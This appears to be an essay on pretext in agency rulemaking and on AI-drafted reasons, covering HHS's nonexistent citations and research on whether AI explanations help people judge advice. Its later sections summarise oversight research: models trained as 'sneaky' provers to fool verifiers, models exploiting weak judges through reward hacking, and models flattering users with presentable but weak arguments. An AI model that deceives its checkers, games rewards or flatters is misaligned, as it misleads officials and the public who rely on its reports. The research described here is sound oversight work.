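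This count of cases doesn't show how often judges withheld their trust without the total number of cases that involved disputed facts. Measuring how much has changed would require applying the same method to earlier administrations. A judge who expresses distrust has not necessarily found a pretext. The arbitrary-and-capricious cases are the weakest evidence, because agencies lose such cases under every president, often for leaving something out.

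The number of cases agencies lose may also depend on how freely officials talk. Just Security notes that senior officials have openly stated their aims and their agencies have then given technical reasons instead, which makes the mismatch easy to prove. A more discreet administration could be just as insincere and lose fewer cases.

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court applied the census reasoning to a president. The case concerned the removal of a Federal Reserve governor, whom the president may dismiss only for cause. Roberts repeated the census opinion's line that judges "are not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". He warned that almost any past misstep could otherwise serve as a pretext.

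Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court's Rejection of the "Presumption of Regularity"* interprets this as permission to examine a president's motives, but acknowledges that the Court may only have set a high standard for what counts as cause. Thomas cited a 1926 precedent that he believed required the Court to presume the president's reasons were valid.

### Do insincere reasons still constrain officials?

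Some scholars think that courts should not look for sincerity. Seidenfeld, in *The Irrelevance of Politics for Arbitrary and Capricious Review*, argues that an agency's reasons are justifications and need not be its motives. An official may act to please the president as long as the rule can be defended without mentioning the president. Defending the rule this way forces the agency to reveal its trade-offs, and voters can then hold politicians responsible for them. In this view, an insincere official still has to find a good argument, which may not exist for a bad policy.

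Seidenfeld was answering Kathryn Watts, who wanted agencies to be able to cite political influence openly. He thought this would let them hide value judgments behind the president's wishes and skip the analysis. He also pointed out that outsiders often get motives wrong. Elena Kagan, then a law professor, had suggested that the FDA regulated cigarettes at President Clinton's behest, but the agency's former head described Clinton as approving work that was already under way.

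The seat belt case supports Seidenfeld. NHTSA's new leaders could not justify ignoring airbags, and they lost without any inquiry into their motives.

The census case is harder for him. The need for a respectable reason slowed Ross down, since his staff spent much of 2017 looking for a department willing to request the citizenship question. But they found one, and five Justices thought the resulting explanation was good enough. If only the justification matters, the case should have ended there, as Thomas argued.

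Roberts answered that courts and the public need genuine reasons to scrutinize, and he called Ross's explanation "more of a distraction". The Census Bureau's experts had worked on how best to produce voting-rights data. Nobody could offer evidence about whether the citizenship question served Ross's real purpose, because nobody outside his circle knew that purpose. An agency can therefore give a false reason that passes every check on its content but leads people with useful knowledge to work on the wrong problem.

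EPA's earlier reasons did constrain it on the waivers, since Howell could hold the agency to what it had written for decades. But EPA had also chosen a route that did not require it to defend the policy. It only had to tell Congress that the waivers were rules, and the senators could repeal them without giving any reason.

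## What changes when AI writes the agency's reasons?

Commerce Department staff spent much of 2017 looking for a respectable reason to ask about citizenship on the census. Today an official can get a draft of such a reason in minutes from a language model (software that writes text in response to instructions). Because the draft takes almost no effort, a long explanation is now weaker evidence that the agency valued the rule or did its research. Judges therefore have to rely more on what outsiders can check, and on opponents willing to check it.

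### What agencies have announced and what has leaked

Agencies' announcements describe fairly limited uses. Congress requires agencies to publish inventories of how they use AI, and Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, notes that many of the listed uses concern rulemaking. Several agencies are developing tools that sort public comments. The Treasury Department reported a tool that can identify regulations to repeal and draft the documents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to analyze comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

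The evidence for more ambitious plans comes mainly from leaks and anonymous interviews. In July 2025 the *Washington Post* reported on a leaked presentation in which DOGE proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations by January 2026, with software drafting the documents and lawyers editing them. Ascher and Lewis write in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that DOGE allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal and 0.01 seconds for each public comment. At that pace, a reviewer would have about four seconds per page for an explanation as long as the SEC's 179 pages on share buybacks, and under three hours for a million comments.

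Nobody has shown that agencies carried out this plan. Ascher and Lewis observed that the flood of repeals DOGE expected in the fall of 2025 had not arrived. Christopher Sweet, a DOGE associate, did build a deregulation tool called SweetREX and pitched it to the Department of Housing and Urban Development, planning to extend it to other agencies. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes AI in rulemaking, says it is unclear whether DOGE ever used the tool. The housing department has not commented.

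In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Transportation Department planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini model, citing department records and interviews with six staff members. According to meeting notes, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues, "We want good enough." He wanted a complete draft ready for White House review within 30 days of the initial idea, and said Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to write one.

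More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration the month before. Some recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work, and that most of a preamble is "word salad". When he typed in a topic, Gemini produced something resembling a proposed rule, but one staff member remembered that the regulatory text was missing. One staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which had not yet been published. Two of the administration's technology officials doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider effort, and one called it "a marketing thing".

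A critique in Tech Policy Press argued that the department would be letting AI make the decisions as well as write them up. The reporting supports this only in part. Zerzan's remarks were about how quickly AI could write drafts, and senior officials could still have chosen the policies. But an official who thinks the explanation is word salad has little reason to make sure it includes what the department's engineers know.

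### Hennepin County v. HHS

In August 2026 a federal judge considered agency documents that appeared to contain mistakes made by AI. The documents concerned grants for preventing teenage pregnancy, which Congress has funded since 2010. By law, three-quarters of the grant money must go to copying programs "proven effective through rigorous evaluation", and the other quarter pays for testing new ideas. For 2026 Congress provided $101 million for the grants, and in the next sentence of the law it set aside $35 million for education that promotes only abstinence.

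The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wanted a different program. In July 2025 it issued a notice restricting what grant recipients could teach, and in October Judge Howell, who later heard the California waiver case, struck the notice down as vague and unexplained. On June 23, 2026, HHS issued two new invitations to apply for grants. Applicants had to include abstinence education and promote "body literacy", which HHS defined as understanding how the body functions "in a state of health". They also had to avoid "normalizing" sexual activity among minors and follow HHS's priorities against diversity programs and "gender ideology". HHS cut the grant period from five years to two and gave extra points to applicants who had never held one of these grants. Three days later it canceled nearly all the existing grants, which had two years left.

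Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and a nonprofit that sets standards for sex education sued in July. Kate Talmor, one of the lawyers on Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026), looked up the seven articles HHS cited in the invitations. Two did not appear to exist. Three others were not in the journals HHS named, although the listed authors had published similarly titled articles elsewhere.

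The closest real articles also gave HHS's claims little support. According to the plaintiffs' brief, which Public Citizen (2026) published, HHS had cited one article as evidence about how adolescents make sexual decisions, but the closest real article was about infections among adults with several partners. HHS had cited another for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to stay abstinent, but the closest match was a review of how well fertility-tracking methods work for family planning. The plaintiffs inferred that HHS had probably drafted the invitations with AI.

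In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), Judge Christopher Cooper called the missing and mismatched studies "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" but made no finding about how HHS had written the documents. The government's lawyers offered little defense of the policy, saying that the emergency schedule left no room for a full discussion. HHS did not answer the *Washington Post*'s request for comment, according to HealthDay (2026).

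HealthDay's report gives the citations more weight than they had in the decision. They take up a few lines of a 61-page opinion, and Cooper found plenty of other faults:

- HHS had not defined terms such as "normalizing", so applicants could not tell what it prohibited.
- It had offered no evidence for requiring abstinence education everywhere, though Congress had funded that separately.
- It required body literacy in programs that had to be proven effective, while admitting that the country had almost no standards for teaching it.
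- It had departed from its earlier policy without acknowledging or explaining the change.

HHS would very likely have lost even if its seven citations had been accurate. At the hearing, its lawyer said that not every program had to address abstinence or body literacy. Cooper rejected that argument under the *Chenery* principle because HHS itself had written the opposite.

In his *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Cooper barred HHS from implementing the new policy until he had decided the case. The agency could not award money under the new criteria, but it could issue new invitations under the old ones. He left the cancellations in place because the grants may count as contracts, and a different court, the Court of Federal Claims, hears many contract disputes with the government. The nonprofit had no grant, so it probably avoided this problem, but it had not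 shown the kind of lasting harm that would justify an emergency order. King County, Washington, had told the court that within two months it would run out of money to continue an unfinished study, and that most of the past three years' work on it would be wasted.

### Why the plaintiffs caught the mistake

Checking whether an article exists takes no medical knowledge. HHS had cited only seven articles, so Talmor needed just the journals and an afternoon or so. Her clients were losing their grants, which gave them a strong reason to look. Cooper could see the problem by reading her declaration.

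If a cited article does not exist, a court also knows that nobody at the agency read it before relying on it. Courts can rarely observe whether anyone at an agency read a cited source.

Other mistakes that language models make are harder to find. Someone has to read a real article to discover that it doesn't support the agency's claim, and for a toxicology paper that person may need to be a toxicologist. If a model cites only the studies that favor the agency's position, every reference will be accurate, and only someone who knows the field will notice what is missing. Ascher warns that models tend to tell users what they want to hear and will produce weak but presentable arguments on request. A careless agency can easily remove invented citations by having someone look them up before publication, so the next HHS document may have accurate references even if its staff have thought no harder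 about the policy.

The agency had also written unusually little in the HHS case. In May 2025 the White House published a long report on children's health, produced under the HHS secretary, with 522 footnotes. According to HealthDay, the *Washington Post* found that several of the cited studies did not exist and at least 21 links were dead. Dead links are common and don't prove that anyone used AI, but nonexistent studies are harder to explain. Checking 522 references takes much longer than checking seven, and checking the thousands in a large rule would take longer still.

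Grants are exempt from notice and comment, so nobody had a formal opportunity to point out the missing studies before HHS began accepting applications. In an ordinary rulemaking, a commenter could have pointed them out, and HHS would have had to correct or defend the references.

### Does it matter who wrote the reasons?

Lawyers disagree about whether a judge should look only at the finished explanation or also at how the agency produced it. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, expect courts to look mainly at the finished rule. The Act does not prohibit agencies from using software to gather evidence or suggest policies. A rule that ignores key evidence will fail whether a person or an AI wrote it. But if the rule weighs the evidence, considers alternatives and answers the important comments, they think a court is unlikely to ask about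 AI without some outside reason for suspicion.

Their position fits *State Farm*, since the insurers did not need to know who had drafted NHTSA's explanation to show that the agency had ignored airbags. It also fits *Vermont Yankee*'s limit on courts inventing new procedures. But fluent text can be poor evidence that the agency considered the problem, because AI models write fluently whether or not they are right.

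Ascher and Lewis, who work for the legal group Governing for Impact, argue that the law requires real human involvement. Section 553 lets an agency act only "after consideration" of the comments, and courts expect it to examine the data and reason its way to a decision. They believe an official who spends 12 minutes approving a machine's proposal has not done these things, even if the proposal reads well.

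Language models have been compared with the computer models that agencies have long used to predict, for example, how pollution spreads. Courts require an agency to explain the assumptions behind such a model and defend them against criticism. By the same reasoning, an agency would have to explain why it chose a particular language model, how it prompted the model, how it checked the results, and why it trusts those results.

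The comparison is useful but imperfect. An opposing engineer can usually rerun a pollution model with the same data, get the same answer, and then change one assumption to see how that affects the result. The model's equations are also the steps that produce its result. A language model may answer the same question differently each time. Ascher suggests asking it repeatedly, since disagreement among the answers is a sign of uncertainty. Jones and Ünel warn that even then, an agency may be unable to confirm that the justification a language model gives reflects how it reached its answer.

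Ascher and Lewis also suggest that using AI might violate an agency's duty not to prejudge a rule, because officials could prompt a model so that it cannot concede a point. They acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has ever met the demanding test for proving a closed mind. The model's inflexibility also hardly matters if an official reads the objections and could still change course.

Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, would have courts vary their scrutiny. They propose three considerations:

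- **How much Congress left to the agency's judgment.** A court should look harder if the statute left the agency to make most of the value choices.
- **What the AI did.** Drafting a rule deserves more suspicion than finding a fact or summarizing a document for an expert who can check it.
- **What is at stake.** Rules that affect people's rights or safety deserve closer review.

Orbea and Froude argue partly that AI currently cannot weigh evidence and give reasons. That is a weak foundation for a legal test because models are improving quickly, and Orbea and Froude concede that future advances might remove some of their concerns. Their argument about values is likely to last longer. In one of their examples, an agency setting a policy on where to house pregnant teenagers who have crossed the border alone must choose among competing priorities, and voters can hold an official responsible for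 that choice but not software.

Courts usually defer more when Congress has given an agency broad discretion. Oddly, under Orbea and Froude's first consideration, courts would defer less in these cases if the agency used AI. An agency could then lose the benefit of a broad statute by disclosing that it had used a language model.

Skerry (2026), writing for Public Citizen, says the government should not use AI in rulemaking at all, but offers recommendations because agencies are already using it.

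### Sorting the comments

Comment sorting may be one of the hardest uses of AI to check, even though it looks like the safest. Ascher proposes that agencies use a model only when verifying its work takes less effort than doing the work. A lawyer can quickly check whether a rule fits one court decision that the model has discussed. Checking that the rule fits every relevant decision would take much longer, because the lawyer would have to look for the ones the model missed.

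Comments raise the same problem. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 different comments, 100 of which raise points that it must answer, and the software finds 95 of them. It sets aside the other 9,905, including the five it missed. If staff read 200 of those at random, they have only about a 10% chance of finding any of the five. A random check will therefore usually find no missed comments, even though in *Ohio v. EPA* the Supreme Court halted a rule over a single badly answered objection.

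Ascher suggests testing the software on past rulemakings, where staff have already identified the important comments. In the example, this would show that the software misses about one in 20 of them. This is a better measure, but the model may have learned from agencies' published replies to old comments and may do worse on a new subject. Ascher also suggests comparing the software's summaries with comments that staff have independently judged important.

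People whose comments the agency missed provide another check, since they can see that it did not respond. A trade association with lawyers will notice and can sue, but a homeowner who pointed out a real problem probably won't.

People also make mistakes in this work, and agencies often hire contractors to read and summarize comments, as Jones and Ünel point out. Ascher and Lewis cite a D.C. Circuit statement that an agency may breach its duty to consider comments if it relies on "severely skewed" summaries by its staff. That reasoning would apply just as well to summaries by software, but a challenger would have to obtain the summaries to prove they were skewed.

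### The case for AI assistance

Agencies have fewer people to do the work. The Transportation Department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, according to ProPublica. Ascher expects the next administration to face an even worse shortage. If AI makes routine drafting faster, experts could spend more time on research, and agencies might attempt useful rules that they now drop because compiling the record takes too much work.

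AI may be most valuable for criticizing a draft before the public sees it. Ascher recommends asking models to argue against a proposal and list the strongest objections. If NHTSA could have given a capable model the 1977 passive-restraint rule in 1981 and asked what the agency had overlooked in repealing it, the model would probably have mentioned airbags. Officials might still have ignored the answer, but they would have done so knowingly. Jones and Ünel add that an agency is in a stronger position if it chooses among three options that a model has proposed, with the advantages of each, than if it adopts the only option the model proposed.

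The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2023) argued that software that labels the parts of a rule by meaning could also help people outside the agency find the provisions that affect them and write more useful comments. The same software could help agencies find duplication among existing rules.

These benefits depend on how much information staff give the model and how carefully they check its output. A language model learns from what people have written, and Ascher notes that it may do badly on specific questions unless someone gives it the relevant documents. In 1971 no published text described how EPA's contractor had sampled the dust at the Dragon cement plant. A model could have written EPA a fluent explanation of why cement plants could meet the limit that included none of that information. Requiring reasons gets private information out of an agency only if the people who hold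 it help write the reasons.

Writing an argument can also show its author that it has a gap. Ascher quotes the administrative law professor Bridget Dooling: "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." Ascher therefore wants agencies to limit their use of AI to what staff have time to review properly. Under the Transportation Department's plan, by contrast, Gemini would write most of a rule and a shrinking staff would proofread it.

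### Disclosing the model and the prompts

Most of these writers want agencies to reveal more about how they used AI. They differ over what to reveal and to whom.

| Proposal | What the agency would disclose | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Ascher and Lewis | How it chose, developed and prompted the model, how it checked the results, and why it considers them reliable | Courts |
| Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* | Whether and how it used AI, the product and how it obtained it, training data, prompts, outputs, quality checks, and any outside contractors' role | Commenters |
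| Jones and Ünel | The model and its maker, risk assessments, the stages at which it used AI, the inputs, and how it reviewed the outputs | Commenters, who could criticize these choices |
| Orbea and Froude | No fixed list, but more about the model's design and audits when AI did substantive work | Courts |

In a comment on a proposed rule about federal employees, Ascher's group, Governing for Impact, asked the Office of Personnel Management the questions in the second row. He finds a legal basis for them in the duty to disclose the data and assumptions behind a rule, a duty that Kavanaugh has questioned. Ascher admits that the duty may not cover every use of AI.

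Someone who asks in a comment whether the agency used AI has a second basis for the request, because the agency may then owe a reasoned answer. But an agency has to answer only significant comments, and that question alone might not count as one. A comment pointing out that two of the studies the agency cites do not exist almost certainly would.

Agencies have little incentive to disclose that they used AI. Jones and Ünel think that learning about AI use could tip a judge who already distrusts a rule toward striking it down. An agency that used AI carefully may prefer to say nothing, and outsiders can't tell it from an agency that used none. Dye described the same problem with managers' forecasts. The presumption of regularity makes silence even safer. Requiring every agency to state whether it used AI would remove the ambiguity, as long as officials expected to be caught if they answered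 falsely.

Judges could make disclosure less risky by asking how well the agency checked the model's work, without counting AI use against it. Otherwise an agency that fully discloses its tests could do worse in court than one that ran no tests and kept quiet.

Prompts would be the most revealing thing for an agency to disclose. An official who asks a model for the best legal justification for a policy leaves a record much like the internal emails in the census case. That record could show whether anyone also asked for the opposing arguments. It would not prove pretext, since lawyers have always written briefs for decisions their clients have already made.

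Ascher wants the agency's own reviewers to see the prompts so they can tell when a colleague has steered the model toward an answer. Challengers in court would have a harder time getting the prompts, because agencies would probably leave them out of the record, as they do with drafts. Challengers would first need some evidence that the record was incomplete or the stated reason false. Citations to nonexistent studies might help provide that evidence.

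## Do stated reasons help people judge an AI's advice?

An agency can also ask a language model what to do before anyone drafts a rule. Suppose NHTSA had been able to ask one in 1981 whether to repeal the passive-restraint rule, and the model had recommended repeal and given two pages of reasons. The official reading them would have had to accept or reject a proposal from a source that had read far more about car safety, much as the Supreme Court had to judge the decision of a more expert agency in *State Farm*.

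The insurers in *State Farm* could challenge the agency's reasons, but people with opposing interests rarely see an adviser's memo before the official acts on it. If the memo leaves out airbags, the official will notice only if they already know that airbags matter. The lack of objections also isn't evidence that the memo is sound, because opponents had no chance to object.

The official also lacks a court's power to punish. In Gailmard and Patty's model, an agency investigates because it dislikes reversal, but a language model loses nothing when an official rejects its advice. No rule like the *Chenery* principle holds a language model to its original reason. It can produce a new one in seconds, and the official may stop at the first one that sounds right. Developers can penalize bad advice during training, but only if the graders can recognize it.

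The length and polish of a model's reasons show little about whether its advice is good, so officials can learn only from content they can check. But unlike judges, who usually work from a finished record, officials can keep asking questions or ask another model to argue against the advice.

### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI system's explanation helps people decide when to trust it only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. The paper lists 29 tests from earlier studies and checks whether people working with an AI system did better than both the people alone and the system alone. In 24 of the tests, the explanation did not let people check the answer. It typically showed which features had influenced the prediction, such as a defendant's age. People working with the system did better than both in only three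 of those 24 tests, and in those three they also did so without the explanation. In the other five tests, the explanation let people check the answer, and people working with the system did better than both in all five.

Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results were known, which makes the pattern look tidier than it would if they had predicted it in advance. There were also only five successes, all from mazes, trivia and multiple-choice questions. But their explanation for the pattern is plausible. Solving a large maze takes a long time, while checking whether a highlighted path crosses a wall takes seconds. A person can therefore catch a wrong path even if the system is worse at mazes than they are. The check can't show that a maze has no exit, though, because a path that hits a wall only rules out that path.

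*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) used mazes to study *overreliance*, or accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. Earlier studies had found that explanations did not reduce it, and some researchers blamed human psychology. Vasconcelos and colleagues thought people were weighing the effort of checking against the benefit. In five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance on hard mazes, where checking the path saved much more work, but not on easy ones. Overreliance also fell when the explanation was easier to follow and when people earned more for a correct answer.

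A calculation with made-up numbers shows what this implies for an official. Suppose an adviser is wrong 10% of the time, each mistake causes the official 60 minutes of extra work, and checking always finds the mistake. Accepting the advice unchecked then adds 6 minutes of work on average, so a 3-minute check is worthwhile and a 20-minute check is not. If each mistake causes 300 minutes of work, the average rises to 30 minutes and the 20-minute check becomes worthwhile. But if the adviser improves until it is wrong only 1% of the time, the average falls to 3 minutes and the 20-minute check is no longer worthwhile. A better adviser is therefore checked less, and a larger share of its mistakes goes uncaught. The official also considers only his or her own time, while a mistake in a safety rule mostly harms other people.

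### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain anything in prose that sounds knowledgeable. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help people make better judgments. In their study, 320 people each judged 20 cases, such as whether a student would pass a course. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not significantly change people's accuracy, but they made people follow the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The model was GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best systems, but a model that writes better would have the same problem, because a paragraph about a student's study habits gives the reader no way to verify whether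 the student passed.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose participants who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem, which is close to an official's position. The participants, who were high school graduates, judged whether a model had correctly answered hard entrance-exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. There were five conditions, with 25 people in each.

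| What people saw besides the question | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An explanation arguing for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

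In Palod and colleagues' study, the two-sided explanation was the only kind that clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers, but people who saw the full reasoning judged just as well overall. These results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided explanation really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of five or six points could easily be chance. The one-sided explanation made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, which is consistent with what Marusich and colleagues found.

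Another 2026 study, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a large benefit from explanations. People answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its prediction got 48.5% right, and those who also saw its explanation got 72.5%. When the model was wrong, however, even people who saw explanations found the correct answer less than half the time. To reach 72.5% overall, they must have agreed with the model's correct answers more than 87% of the time.

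This result fits Fok and Weld's theory, because an LSAT question contains almost everything a reader needs to check an argument about it. But Fok and Weld had judged that the written explanations in an earlier test on logic questions did not let people check the answer. Either models now write explanations that are easier to check, or it is hard to predict which explanations people can check.

Links to sources may help where explanations alone do not. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources that people could verify reduced reliance on wrong ones. But according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), few people in such studies look at the sources. An official who asks a model for advice seldom has as strong a reason to check its sources as the plaintiffs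 in *Hennepin County* had to look up HHS's citations.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Instead of asking people to check harder, developers can try to make the reasons easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, compared this aim with requiring courts to publish written opinions. They worked at OpenAI and used grade-school math problems with known answers. Their method repeats these steps:

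1. Train a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. Reward a larger model, when told to be "helpful", for correct solutions that convince the verifier.
3. Reward the same large model, when told to be "sneaky", for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
4. Train the verifier again on a mixture that includes the new solutions.

Kirchner and colleagues then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training the large model only for correct answers made its solutions long and hard to follow, and people judged them less accurately. After the model was trained for checkability, people could judge its helpful solutions about as well as the original model's, and it solved many more problems than the original. It still solved fewer than the version trained only for correct answers, a loss researchers call the *legibility tax*.

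The mistakes in the sneaky solutions also became subtler from round to round, and people found them harder to spot, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result came from a pilot study with design flaws. The training worked with a verifier that had about a thousandth of the large model's computing power, but became unstable with one that had a ten-thousandth. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor settings as the cause, but suspected that a verifier may be too weak to check some solutions. An official may likewise be unable to check some advice from a model that knows far more chemistry.

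*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes avoiding the tax by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check. The rewriting made solutions easier to follow without lowering accuracy, although the researchers left tests with people to future work. The rewritten solution lets the verifier check the answer but need not show how the model reached it. Similarly, Seidenfeld sees an agency's reasons as justifications that need not be its motives.

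For a math problem that is enough, because a correct solution is correct regardless of who wrote it or why. But the training depends on known answers, and nobody has a list of policy questions with the right answers. Developers would have to train on something else and hope that the habit of writing checkable answers carries over to policy.

### Giving the adviser an opponent

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than either. They hoped that exposing a false claim would be easier than defending one. Debate gives the official the opposing parties who would otherwise be missing. Experimenters usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. They often assign that adviser the wrong answer half the time, so consultancy looks worse than asking a model for its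 honest opinion.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the debaters could read a story that the judges could not. Judges were right 84% of the time after hearing two human debaters and 74% after hearing one human adviser, and the dishonest advisers fooled them 40% of the time. With AI models in those roles, debate had no advantage, and judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after hearing one adviser. The AI debaters quoted less than half as much of the story as the human debaters did. So the judges benefited when opponents revealed hidden evidence, as Striker did with the kiln tests, and the AI debaters revealed too little of it.

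*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found that debates between AI systems helped people judge claims about COVID-19. The 68 participants could question the systems as they argued. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after a debate but fell from 61% to 60% after a session with a single adviser. Participants who started out right and then heard an adviser argue for the wrong answer stayed right only 49% of the time, even though they could question it.

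Rahman and colleagues also measured whether the judges were as confident as they should have been, using the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the probability someone states and what turns out to be true. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser. With the single adviser, they did worse than if they had said 50% every time.

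The newest study with human judges supports debate, but the judges still did poorly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. They led about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief. Judges had to pick the true statement from a pair, so random guessing would have scored 50%. Debate raised their accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser did not help (51% before and 49% after). On a related question that the debaters had not discussed, accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, which could easily have been chance. Groups of judges with weighted votes did best, improving from 46% to 65%.

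Carro and colleagues got mixed results when weaker AI models did the judging. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance. These results matter because an official with hundreds of recommendations to review will be tempted to let another model do it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. One model solved coding and logic problems, another criticized the solution if it disagreed, and a weaker model judged. The judge could see the whole problem, so neither side had hidden evidence. Debate beat a single adviser in three of five combinations of models, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at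 telling right solutions from wrong ones. In those two, the judge also checked much less after a critique and treated the criticism as testimony to summarize. With only five combinations, this explanation is a hypothesis more than a rule. It suggests that an official should check a critic's objection. A single critique gave most of the benefit, so the official could skip the rest of the debate.

Developers can also train models through debate, which supplies something like the missing penalty. A model rewarded for convincing a weaker judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem known as *reward hacking*. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model on math problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while the answers got worse. When they trained the model both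 to solve problems and to criticize solutions, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the rewards came from an answer key.

The critic also had a limit of 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge favored long criticisms. The limit fixed this, though Kenton and colleagues admit that it also prevents a critic from explaining a complicated point. Agencies and commenters have a similar incentive to write too much, but no similar limit applies to what they put into a rulemaking record.

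### Mathematics, where nobody has to trust the author

A person checking a claim can go wrong because the check is too weak or because they carry it out badly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the person as the verifier in a mathematical model and bases its guarantees on how often each error happens. Suppose, for illustration, that a correctly performed check misses a false claim 20% of the time, and that the person has a 10% chance of botching a check, in which case it misses every false claim. A single check then misses a false claim 28% of the time, and three independent checks all miss it about 2% of the time. But if the person botches checks because of a misunderstanding that affects all three, the chance that they all miss it is about 11%.

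Mathematicians can now avoid most of this. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day OpenAI had the proof in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones. The company published both versions eight days after the proof, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A mathematician who distrusts OpenAI can run the checker without asking how hard the model worked or whether a rival has looked for mistakes. Scientific American wrote of an earlier OpenAI proof, about the equations for flowing fluids, that Lean certification "all but guarantees its correctness".

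Even after a machine has checked a proof, people need to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the announcement, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* This is a much smaller job than reading the proof. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI's August 2026 release had 249 pages of results, and a reader who trusts Lean can concentrate on the statements.

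The checker also verifies only what someone has written in its formal language. In December 2026 OpenAI published six papers on a famous conjecture about four-dimensional spheres. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture, while the papers describe infinitely many. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the company's earlier results, quotes its warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The same model wrote the checked and unchecked proofs, so the checker is a reader's only reason to trust some more than others.

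OpenAI described its October manuscripts as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organize groups to make sense of them. People can be certain that a proof is correct before anyone understands it, and an official might likewise receive correct advice without being able to explain it to a court.

### Why policy advice has no such checker

Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from its premises, but in policy people mostly disagree about the premises. NHTSA's case for repeal was roughly that the rule would cost $1 billion, that belt use would rise only a little, and that a small rise did not justify the cost, so the agency should repeal the rule. A checker could confirm that the last step follows from the others, but not how many drivers would leave an automatic belt attached or how much a life is worth.

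It would also miss the omission of airbags. Unlike a valid proof, which stays valid whatever it leaves out, good advice can become bad when somebody mentions another option. The official would need a complete list of the options and considerations that matter, and no checker can supply one.

Waiting for the outcome does not settle whether the advice was right either. If the agency had kept the rule, it could have counted the deaths that followed, but not the deaths that would have followed repeal. Fok and Weld note that for some problems, no explanation will let a person verify the answer. Much policy advice contains at least one such problem, but other parts of it are easier to check.

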